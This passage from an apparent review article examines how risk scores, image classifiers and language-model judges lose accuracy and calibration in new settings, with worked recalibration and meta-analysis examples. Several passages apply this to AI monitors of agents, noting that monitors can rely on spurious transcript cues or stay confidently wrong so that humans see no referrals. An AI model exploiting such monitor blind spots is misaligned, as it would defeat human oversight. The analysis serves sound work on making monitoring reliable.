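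A model can also do well on one external test and worse on the next. The American Heart Association's PREVENT model estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. When its developers validated it on data from 3.3 million people, it had an AUROC of 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men, slightly better than in the data they built it on. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the models that European and British guidelines recommend, using volunteers in the UK Biobank. None of the three had an AUROC above 0.75 for women or 0.70 for men, and they overestimated risk, especially in older people.

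The UK Biobank's narrower age range may explain some of that decline. The Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, while PREVENT covers ages 30 to 79, and age is the strongest predictor of heart disease. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of another heart-disease model, whose AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. The narrower age range would not by itself explain the overestimated risks.

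### Cues that belong to one hospital

An average decline does not reveal what a model was relying on. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) investigated this for a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. According to a summary by Van Calster and colleagues, the project used 17,587 images from 6,768 patients, divided at random into training and test sets, and the model's AUROC on the test set was 0.78.

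The researchers then matched test patients with and without a fracture on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on how the hospital had handled the X-ray, including the scanner's make and model and the priority of the order, the AUROC fell to 0.52, almost the level of guessing.

The two drops mean different things. Older people break their hips more often whichever hospital treats them, so a model that infers age from an X-ray is using a relationship that holds at other hospitals. But if a hospital sends its urgent cases to one scanner, that scanner's images will contain more fractures, and a model that identifies the scanner can use this pattern only until the hospital buys new equipment or changes its routine. A random split cannot expose this problem, because the training and test images come from the same scanners.

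An AUROC of 0.52 on matched patients suggests that the model got very little from the fracture itself. It does not predict the AUROC at another hospital, which could be higher because some of the same habits may exist there. Developers can run the same check on an AI overseer using only data from the source setting. If harmful transcripts in a test set tend to be longer than harmless ones, or come from a different logging system, developers can compare harmful and harmless transcripts of equal length from the same system and see how much the AUROC drops.

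Inputs can also change meaning because people record them differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians. Clinicians who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

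More precise measurements can make a model's probabilities less accurate. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated models whose predictor was measured more or less precisely at the new site than in development, and found that the mismatch could worsen calibration as well as ranking. Suppose a developer builds a model on patients' own reports of their weight, and a hospital then enters weights from a scale. Because self-reports are noisy, the model learned to rely on them only a little. It will therefore respond too weakly to the accurate figures, and its predictions will be too close to the average.

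### EuroSCORE and the passage of time

EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its accuracy over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, the score predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

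The two figures moved apart because different things drove them. Patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. Surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare were also improving, but the score had no term for that. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on frail patients as results improved.

Throughout the decade the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. A frail patient having complex surgery was still at greater risk than a fit one having a routine bypass. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed that the score overstated deaths by a factor of 2.7. Health services also use such scores to judge surgical units. In 2011 a unit with an ordinary mix of patients and a death rate of 5.6%, twice the national rate, would have looked better than expected.

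More flexible models drift too. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for predicting kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals, built on patients from 2003 with methods that included logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. By 2012 all of them overestimated the risk, although the AUROC had stayed around 0.75. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* that only periodic refitting or a continuously updating model can counteract such drift.

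EuroSCORE's successor, EuroSCORE II, was developed on data from 22,381 patients at 154 hospitals in 43 countries. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 operations performed in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. It ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89 in each three-month period. But despite the breadth of its development data, it predicted too many deaths in every period, from the start of the study. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, with no substantial trend.

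Using a risk model can make its predictions wrong. If doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk and the treatment works, fewer of them die than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody then observes what would have happened without the treatment. If an AI overseer's alarms prompted developers to retrain the worst-behaved agents, the overseer would start to look overcautious for the same reason, and loosening it on that evidence could be a mistake.

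### Correcting the intercept and the slope

Many risk scores are logistic regressions. Such a model adds up a patient's risk factors, each with its own weight, and then adds a constant called the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Recalibration leaves the weights' relative sizes alone and adjusts the result with two numbers:

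logit(new p) = a + b × logit(old p).

Changing *a* while keeping *b* at 1 shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. This is the intercept correction, and it suits a case like EuroSCORE, where the ranking is sound but the overall level of predicted risk is wrong. In the 2011 figures, the observed 2.8% has log-odds of −3.55 and the predicted 7.6% has log-odds of −2.50, so *a* is about −1.05. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Adding −1.05 gives −2.44, which is a risk of about 8%. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by 0.35.

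The calculation is approximate because it treats the average risk as one patient's risk. Real patients' risks vary widely, so a shift of −1.05 would leave their average prediction slightly above 2.8%. With individual records, a statistician would instead find the *a* that makes the total number of predicted deaths equal the number observed.

The number *b* is the calibration slope. It is 1 when the spread of the predictions is right and below 1 when they are too extreme, which often happens when developers fit a complicated model to few cases. With a slope of 0.5 and no change to the intercept, a predicted 90% becomes 75% and a predicted 10% becomes 25%.

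Resetting only the baseline risk can make a model's calibration much more consistent across countries. Riley and colleagues describe a model of survival after breast cancer that researchers tested in eight countries. The calibration slope expected in a new country ranged from 0.41 to 1.58 before any correction, and from 0.93 to 1.08 after the researchers reset the baseline risk in each country. The risk factors had much the same effects everywhere, and only the background death rate had differed.

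A correction that works in one place can be wrong for another. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 112 validations of three American heart-disease models, each with a version for men and one for women. On average, observed cases were between 58% and 79% of the number predicted. The calibration slope was close to 1 for five of the six versions, so the error was mainly in the baseline. But one of the models underestimated risk in Chinese and Korean populations, so lowering its predictions everywhere would have made them less accurate there.

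Gulati and colleagues measured how much such corrections help in general. Changing the intercept cut the average calibration error by a median of 56%, and changing both the intercept and the slope cut it by 93%. The share of tests showing harm at some threshold fell from 91% to 73% with a new intercept, to 53% with a new slope as well, and to 48% with every weight re-estimated. The team corrected each model with the same trial data used to judge it, so these figures probably overstate the gains slightly.

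### What to expect at the next site

A model's average performance at other hospitals predicts its performance at the next one poorly, as with Epic's deterioration index. Random-effects meta-analysis estimates both that average and how much the model's true performance varies from place to place.

Suppose researchers have tested a model at *k* sites. Each site's result differs from the overall average because the model really is better or worse there and because the site's limited sample adds chance error. The method assumes that the true results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and it estimates both, giving more weight to sites with more precise results. Researchers usually work with the log-odds of the AUROC and the logarithm of the observed-to-predicted ratio, which fit a normal distribution better than the raw figures, and convert back at the end.

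A 95% confidence interval for μ covers only the uncertainty about the average. The 95% prediction interval covers the true result at a new site:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

Here μ̂ and τ̂ are the estimates, SE is the standard error of μ̂, and *t* is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. Riley and colleagues analysed the results of QRISK2, a British heart-disease score, at 364 general practices. They found an average AUROC of 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was much wider, from 0.76 to 0.88.

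Researchers used 24 cohorts from 16 countries to test a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with Covid-19 will die. The table shows the results, reported by Van Calster and colleagues, alongside those for QRISK2 and a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that Riley and colleagues discuss.

| Model | Tested in | Measure | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths | 24 cohorts | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
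| Covid-19 deaths | 24 cohorts | Observed / predicted | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Covid-19 deaths | 24 cohorts | Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 12 studies | Observed / predicted | 0.98 | 0.37–2.63 |
| QRISK2 | 364 practices | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.76–0.88 |

The thrombosis model is almost perfectly calibrated on average, but in a new population it could predict anywhere from less than half to nearly three times the actual number of cases.

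At a new hospital, the Covid model's AUROC could be anywhere from barely useful to very good. The model could predict about four deaths for every real one, or there could be nearly twice as many real deaths as it predicted. The whole interval for the calibration slope lies below 1, so the model's predictions will almost certainly be too extreme at any new hospital, and a hospital with no data of its own could reasonably pull them towards the average. There is no similar general correction for the level of risk, because the interval for the ratio of real to predicted deaths extends well to either side of 1.

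Testing at more sites narrows the interval, but only up to a point. With three sites *t* is 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. With five sites *t* is 3.2, and with 24 it is 2.1. Beyond that the interval hardly shrinks, because τ measures real variation between sites, which more data cannot reduce. If researchers tested the Covid model on hundreds of further cohorts and the variation stayed the same, the interval for its AUROC would narrow only from 0.63–0.87 to about 0.64–0.86.

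All of this holds only for a new site that resembles the ones already tested. Damen and colleagues say the interval gives the likely performance in future studies comparable to those in the analysis. A prediction interval from 24 hospital cohorts would not apply to a nursing home, just as one from 24 companies' coding agents would not apply to a customer-service bot.

### Whether a model can ever count as validated

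Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Populations differ, people measure things differently, and both change over time, so an external validation shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. They reject the common practice of declaring a model valid because its AUROC exceeded a threshold such as 0.7. They also question some journals' requirement that every new model come with one external validation, since authors may then report whichever test came out well.

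Testing a model in one new setting can reveal little about how it will perform in others. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used data from 14 earlier studies to predict outcomes after brain haemorrhage. They tested the model on each study in turn after fitting it on the other 13. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. Some of the studies were tiny, but results also differed widely between the larger ones. From the intercepts they report, a predicted 20% risk of a poor outcome would correspond to an actual risk of about 8% among the 433 patients in Utrecht and about 29% among the 1,500 at Columbia University. A research team with access to only one of the 14 studies would have published a single figure and could not have estimated τ.

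If results from elsewhere are such a weak guide to local performance, each hospital could test the model on its own patients before using it, and keep testing. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a model is used and suggest monitoring afterwards. A stronger position is that recurring local tests should replace external validation altogether.

A local test is also a snapshot, of last year's patients, so the argument about snapshots supports local tests only up to a point. EuroSCORE's history shows the risk of relying on one for long. The argument does undermine the word "validated". *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) similarly calls the term misleading, because it suggests a yes or no answer when the aim is to measure performance.

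A more practical objection is that many sites have too few cases. The usual rule of thumb is at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. Debray and colleagues cite a review in which 79% of the published validation studies of Covid models had fewer than 100. Even with a national registry, van Dijk and colleagues needed three months of heart operations from the whole of the Netherlands to collect about 100 deaths. The 16 centres therefore averaged six or seven deaths each per quarter. An average centre would wait almost four years for 100 deaths and nearly eight for 200, by which time the earliest cases would be out of date. If it recalibrated every quarter instead, it would mostly be adjusting to random variation, because chance alone can vary the quarterly count between two and twelve.

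Local and national results can also conflict. An earlier study at one Dutch centre found that EuroSCORE II underestimated deaths, but van Dijk and colleagues found that it overestimated them nationally. The centre may have differed from the rest of the country, or its study may have been too small to give a reliable result.

Some sites could not test a model even if they had enough patients. Gulati and colleagues could test only 15% of the models they considered, most often because the trial records lacked a required variable. They add that updating a model is often not feasible. A small clinic with no statistician, or a small company with nobody to label its agents' actions, has to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

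Van Calster and colleagues concede that if a model did well in tens of varied locations, with recent data and little difference between locations (a small τ), the evidence would be important and reassuring, though not a guarantee. The dispute is then about how many local cases it takes to outweigh the record from other sites.

The Covid model's 24 cohorts provide about as much information about the ratio of observed to predicted deaths at a new hospital as the hospital's own first four deaths would. The chance error in the logarithm of that ratio is roughly 1/√d, where *d* is the number of deaths. The model's prediction interval for the ratio corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.51 on the log scale, which is the chance error from about four deaths. A sensible estimate combines the local ratio with the average elsewhere on the log scale, giving the local ratio a weight of d / (d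 + 4). If a hospital has had ten deaths where the model predicted ten, its own ratio is 1.0, the average elsewhere is 0.65, and the combined estimate is about 0.88.

Results from other places are more useful for predicting how well a score ranks patients than for predicting the level of risk, because the AUROC, which measures ranking, varies less between places and takes far more cases to measure. By a standard approximation, a general practice would need about 70 patients with heart disease or stroke to measure QRISK2's AUROC as precisely as the results from other practices already predict it.

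The two sides of the dispute are therefore strongest on different quantities. Suppose a company audits a random sample of its agents' actions and finds 20 bad ones. It can then estimate how far its monitor's stated risks are too high or too low overall, to within a factor of about 1.5. An AUROC measured on the same sample would be uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the company would learn more about the AUROC from the monitor's results at many other companies, provided that their agents do similar work.

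## Image classifiers whose confidence was tested on shifted data

Researchers who study image classifiers can change one thing at a time. When a risk score is used at a new hospital, the patients, equipment and record-keeping can all change at once, so it is hard to tell which change made its predictions worse. With image classifiers, researchers can blur labeled photographs by a set amount and test the same classifier on both versions. They can also train hundreds of classifiers and check whether those that do best on the original photographs still do best on the altered ones.

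### A benchmark of graded corruptions

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested both the accuracy and the confidence of neural networks on shifted data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They then tested the networks on 80 altered versions of each test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also ran tests with rotated handwritten digits and with data for predicting clicks on online ads, in which they replaced a growing share of the category entries with random ones.

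Blurring a photograph of a frog changes the input but not the correct label, as in covariate shift. Accuracy was bound to fall, and Ovadia and colleagues tested whether confidence would fall with it. If a classifier is right about 60% of the time on blurred photographs and also reports about 60% confidence, its users can see that something is wrong and send doubtful cases to a person.

### Expected calibration error

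These classifiers give each class a probability, and their confidence is the highest of those probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs. It is 95% confident about 500 of them and gets 92% of those right, 75% confident about 300 and gets 69% right, and 55% confident about 200 and gets 55% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.03, 0.06 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the photographs gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.033. On blurred copies, the classifier might be 95% confident about 300 and get 75% right, 75% confident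 about 400 and get 55% right, and 55% confident about 300 and get 40% right. The gaps are then 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, and the ECE is 0.185.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that ignores the image and gives every class a 10% probability has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on the number of bins. With few bins, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within a bin, and with many bins, each contains so few images that chance errors inflate the total. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that in one set of networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated.

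### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks had become overconfident as they grew larger. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them. In one experiment, a stage of training reduced a network's error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made its probabilities worse.

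They found that a simple correction called temperature scaling often worked best. A network computes a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, *T*:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With three classes scoring 4, 2 and 0, the top probability is 87% when *T* is 1 and 67% when *T* is 2. Changing *T* never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the *T* that makes the correct labels most probable overall on labelled images that the network did not train on. With only two classes, this method is the slope correction used for clinical risk scores, with *b* equal to 1/*T* and the intercept unchanged. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the images used to choose *T* come from the same distribution as those the network will classify later.

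A deep ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using such groups to estimate uncertainty. The ensemble's probability for a class is the average of its members' probabilities. If five networks each give a clear photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat, the ensemble's confidence is also 90%. On a blurred photograph, three of them might give cat a 90% chance while the other two give dog a 90% chance. The average is then 58% for cat and 42% for dog, so the ensemble's confidence is much lower than any member's.

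Temperature scaling applies the same *T* to every image. An ensemble can lower its confidence on images unlike its training data, because its members are more likely to disagree about them. This works only if the members make different mistakes. If every member had learned to recognise the scanner instead of the fracture, as in the hip X-ray study, they would all make the same mistakes with high confidence.

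### How the methods separated as the shift grew

In the benchmark's image tests, the main methods all had similarly low ECEs when the corruption was slight, and the table shows how they diverged as it grew more severe. For each method, a quarter of the altered test sets gave an ECE below the lower quartile, and another quarter gave one above the upper quartile. Dropout here means repeating the prediction many times with random parts of one network switched off each time, then averaging the results.

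| Method | CIFAR-10, lower / upper quartile | ImageNet, lower / upper quartile | Ad clicks, lower / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.057 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.141 |

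On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling's ECE was slightly lower than the ensemble's at the lower quartile but much higher at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, the ensemble's advantage grew from 0.009 to 0.076. A developer comparing the two methods only on clean or slightly blurred photographs would have had little reason to train ten networks instead of one. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data.

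Size alone does not explain why the ensemble of ten networks did well, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

Ensembles were not best everywhere, so a finding about which method copes best with a new setting doesn't always hold in other settings. On the advertising data, the ensembles' ECE was no better than that of an unadjusted network, and temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse. One Bayesian method did best on shifted handwritten digits but was hard to get working on ImageNet.

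Methods with formal guarantees have the same weakness. Conformal prediction, which researchers have also applied to language models, returns a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The standard guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones used to set up the method. When the subject changes, the sets can contain the right answer less often than the chosen probability.

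### Newer networks and real changes of setting

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newer designs, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were better calibrated than older ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their calibration worsened more slowly as image corruption increased. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be best calibrated on several sets of unusual images, such as drawings and sculptures.

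Minderer and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Ovadia and colleagues, but the two studies compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which corrects a network's average overconfidence on one kind of data and may not suit another. Minderer and colleagues compared whole designs, some much weaker than others, and large differences in quality are more likely than small ones to persist when the data changes.

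Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in three newer networks. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate on ImageNet than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) (0.094 compared with 0.038) because it was underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the original procedure, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, which made the older networks more overconfident and the newer ones less underconfident.

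Temperature scaling can therefore worsen a newer network's calibration on shifted data. It corrects underconfidence by raising the network's confidence, and a shift that lowers accuracy can then leave the network overconfident. At the strongest level of corruption, a network called EVA had an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

In medical images, the newer networks' ECE no longer fell under shift. Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and another newer network on photographs of skin lesions, then corrupted the photographs. ECE rose as accuracy fell, as it did in older networks, although ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four networks compared. On all four of their medical datasets, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers, whereas Minderer and colleagues' best-calibrated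 networks were non-convolutional.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a benchmark of real changes of setting rather than artificial corruptions. It includes wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years, and tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models across eight tasks, using some of these data alongside chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Models built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated in both the source and target settings than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further.

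They also improved a single model's calibration in the target setting by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for recalibration. This helped even for medical images, but it often made calibration worse in the source setting, perhaps because it lowered the model's confidence in general. Ensembles showed a similar trade-off. Recalibrating each member before averaging gave better calibration in the target setting than recalibrating the average, but often worse calibration in the source setting. A developer who chose the method with the lowest ECE on source data would therefore often reject the one that worked best in the target setting.

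*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs. An encoder converts an image into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on those numbers without changing the encoder. An activation probe on a language model works similarly. On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial data and encoders pretrained on everyday photographs had nearly identical accuracy (85% and 84%) and expected calibration error (ECE, 0.034 and 0.038). Under simulated cloud at the third of five severity levels, average ECE was 0.400 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial data and 0.241 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

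Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be best calibrated on cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The calibration rankings on clean and cloudy images had a τ of 0.07, which means that about 64 of the 120 possible pairs of encoders kept their order, when chance alone would give 60. The accuracy rankings were more stable, with a τ of 0.39, or about 83 pairs. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the rankings also became less alike as noise and motion blur increased. The rankings under moderate and full cloud were much more alike, with a τ of 0.72, so a test under one level of cloud was a better guide to the other level than a test on clean images.

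Temperature scaling barely changed the first group's ECE under cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Ensembles helped somewhat at moderate severity, but for one encoder they made calibration worse under full cloud. Each ensemble combined five linear classifiers on the same encoder, which probably limited how much their predictions could differ. Replacing the linear classifier with a more elaborate statistical model roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

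Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions for a person to check raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images. The gain shrank towards zero as the images became more corrupted, because many of the wrong predictions were confident. An AI overseer that refers only its uncertain cases to a human reviewer could fail in the same way, and the reviewer would see no increase in referrals.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the classifier stayed confident because the satellite-trained encoders' outputs changed less when the image was corrupted, so its input carried little sign of the corruption. They present this as a hypothesis, since one encoder had equally stable outputs and was the least overconfident of all.

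### Predicting accuracy from a straight line

Accuracy can be much more predictable than calibration. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, each on data from one source. They plotted each model's accuracy on source test data against its accuracy on target test data, and in many cases the points lay close to a straight line.

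The line appears when both axes use the probit scale, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and this scale stretches out the crowded values near the limit. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy).

If β is 1 and α is −0.5, every model loses accuracy by an amount that can be predicted from its accuracy on source data. A model with 95% accuracy on source data would have about 87% on target data, one with 90% would have about 78%, and one with 80% would have about 63%.

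The fit is measured by R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line. These are some of the results.

| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-performing region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
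| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

This is the strongest evidence in the image literature that a record can carry over. Models generally stayed on the line when their size, training time or amount of source data changed. But a high R² across models of very different quality does not guarantee that the better of two similar models will still be better on shifted data. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models also followed a different line from the others, so a user would have to know which line applied.

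Finding the line requires testing several models on labelled data from the new setting. A company that had already tested ten monitors on its own traffic might use the line to predict an eleventh monitor's accuracy on that traffic from its developer's test results, but a company testing its first monitor could not. Accuracy is also a poor measure for most monitors, because when bad actions are rare, a monitor that catches nothing can have a nearly perfect accuracy and Brier score.

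*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to find the line without target labels. Anyone can count how often two models give the same answer, whether or not they know the right one. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate of agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow nearly the same line. The method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on source data and on unlabelled target data.
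2. Fit a line to those agreement rates, using the probit scale.
3. Put a model's source accuracy into the equation for that line to estimate its target accuracy.

In the example above, pairs that agreed on 90% of source images would agree on about 78% of target images, which would imply 78% target accuracy for a model with 90% source accuracy. Agreement rates that don't form a line are a warning not to rely on the estimate.

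The method relies on an observed pattern, so it does not contradict the proof that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee calibration. It would fail if the labelling rule changed, because the models' accuracy would change while they agreed with one another exactly as often as before.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

One of the worst failures of the linear relationship between accuracy on original and shifted data was on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which a model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains breast cancer. The test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training slides, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals' slides ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

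The spread remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so it was not just due to bad luck in individual runs. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between source and target accuracy. Training on heavily altered copies of the slides narrowed the spread considerably but did not remove it. A hospital could have learned almost nothing from source accuracy about which of these models would work.

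The linear relation also failed for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, most clearly for random noise added to every pixel. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which the relation depends on how a shift changes the data's covariance, the pattern in which features vary together. The theory correctly predicts the failure under random noise, but applying it requires knowing a good deal about the target data.

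Classifiers that are more accurate on source data are sometimes less accurate on target data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A model may use irrelevant details to fit mislabelled examples, which does little harm on source data but leads it to make errors when those details vary in a new setting. Real transcripts labelled by hurried reviewers could have both problems, so developers of AI overseers cannot assume that the overseer that is more accurate in testing will also be more accurate in use.

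### What a corrupted photograph leaves unchanged

Artificial corruption leaves most of the setting unchanged. The blurred test set contains the same objects in the same proportions, and the same people labelled them by the same rules. Lehmann and colleagues did not add artificial cloud to their image-segmentation tests because the task in one dataset was to find real clouds, and adding cloud would have changed the correct answers.

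When a classifier moves to another institution, the images, the share of positive cases and the labelling rules may all change. In Roschewitz and colleagues' chest X-ray test, the scanners, patients and disease rates changed together. They chose real shifts partly because findings from artificially corrupted images do not always hold for realistic shifts.

Severity levels are also hard to apply in practice. Lehmann and colleagues tuned cloud and noise levels to each dataset, and even identical blur settings represented different distances on the ground. A company buying a monitor cannot tell whether its own traffic corresponds to level 1, where the original ranking of products might still be useful, or to level 3, where it might not.

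None of these tests changes what people use the output for. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Good accuracy supports using it to detect the disease, but a particular clinic would need further evidence to decide whether it should guide referrals or treatment. Similarly, a company might take a monitor that was tested on judging whether users had authorised each command, and use its scores to choose which of two agents to release. Even if the monitor judged authorisation as accurately as before, the agent with fewer unauthorised commands could still do more damage.

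## Language-model judges moved from one task to another

A language-model judge can grade a maths answer, a summary or a computer program with only a small change to the prompt and no retraining, so a company that has tested a judge on one of these tasks could easily use it on the others. The company would then be relying on the old test to show which judge is best at the new task, or how far to trust the probabilities the judge states there.

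### Rankings on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues, who found two consistent but biased judges among the 21 they tested, also compared how the judges ranked on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has pairs of answers labelled with human experts' preferences. JudgeBench labels answers by objective correctness, in subjects that include maths and coding. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. They measured each judge's agreement with the labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

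According to the paper's summary, judges' rankings moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks. The largest move in the paper's results table is 15 places, by Llama 3.3 70B, which is fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Some of the change in rank is because the judges scored so closely on MT-Bench. Their kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so Llama, in fifth place, was 0.05 behind the leader and not far ahead of the 15th judge. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama was 0.59 behind the leader.

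Judges' rankings carried over between JudgeBench and RewardBench. The rank correlation, calculated from the published kappas, was about 0.9, compared with about 0.5 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). How well a judge predicts experts' preferences therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well it recognises correct answers, but its performance on one set of fairly clear-cut answers can be a good guide to its performance on another.

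The judges' consistency also changed with the task. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the typical judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

A good ranking of judges also doesn't help set a score threshold for accepting answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that judges' scores shifted systematically with the language of the answer. A company that accepted every answer above a fixed score could therefore accept very different shares of answers in different languages.

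### 1,176 transfers between tasks

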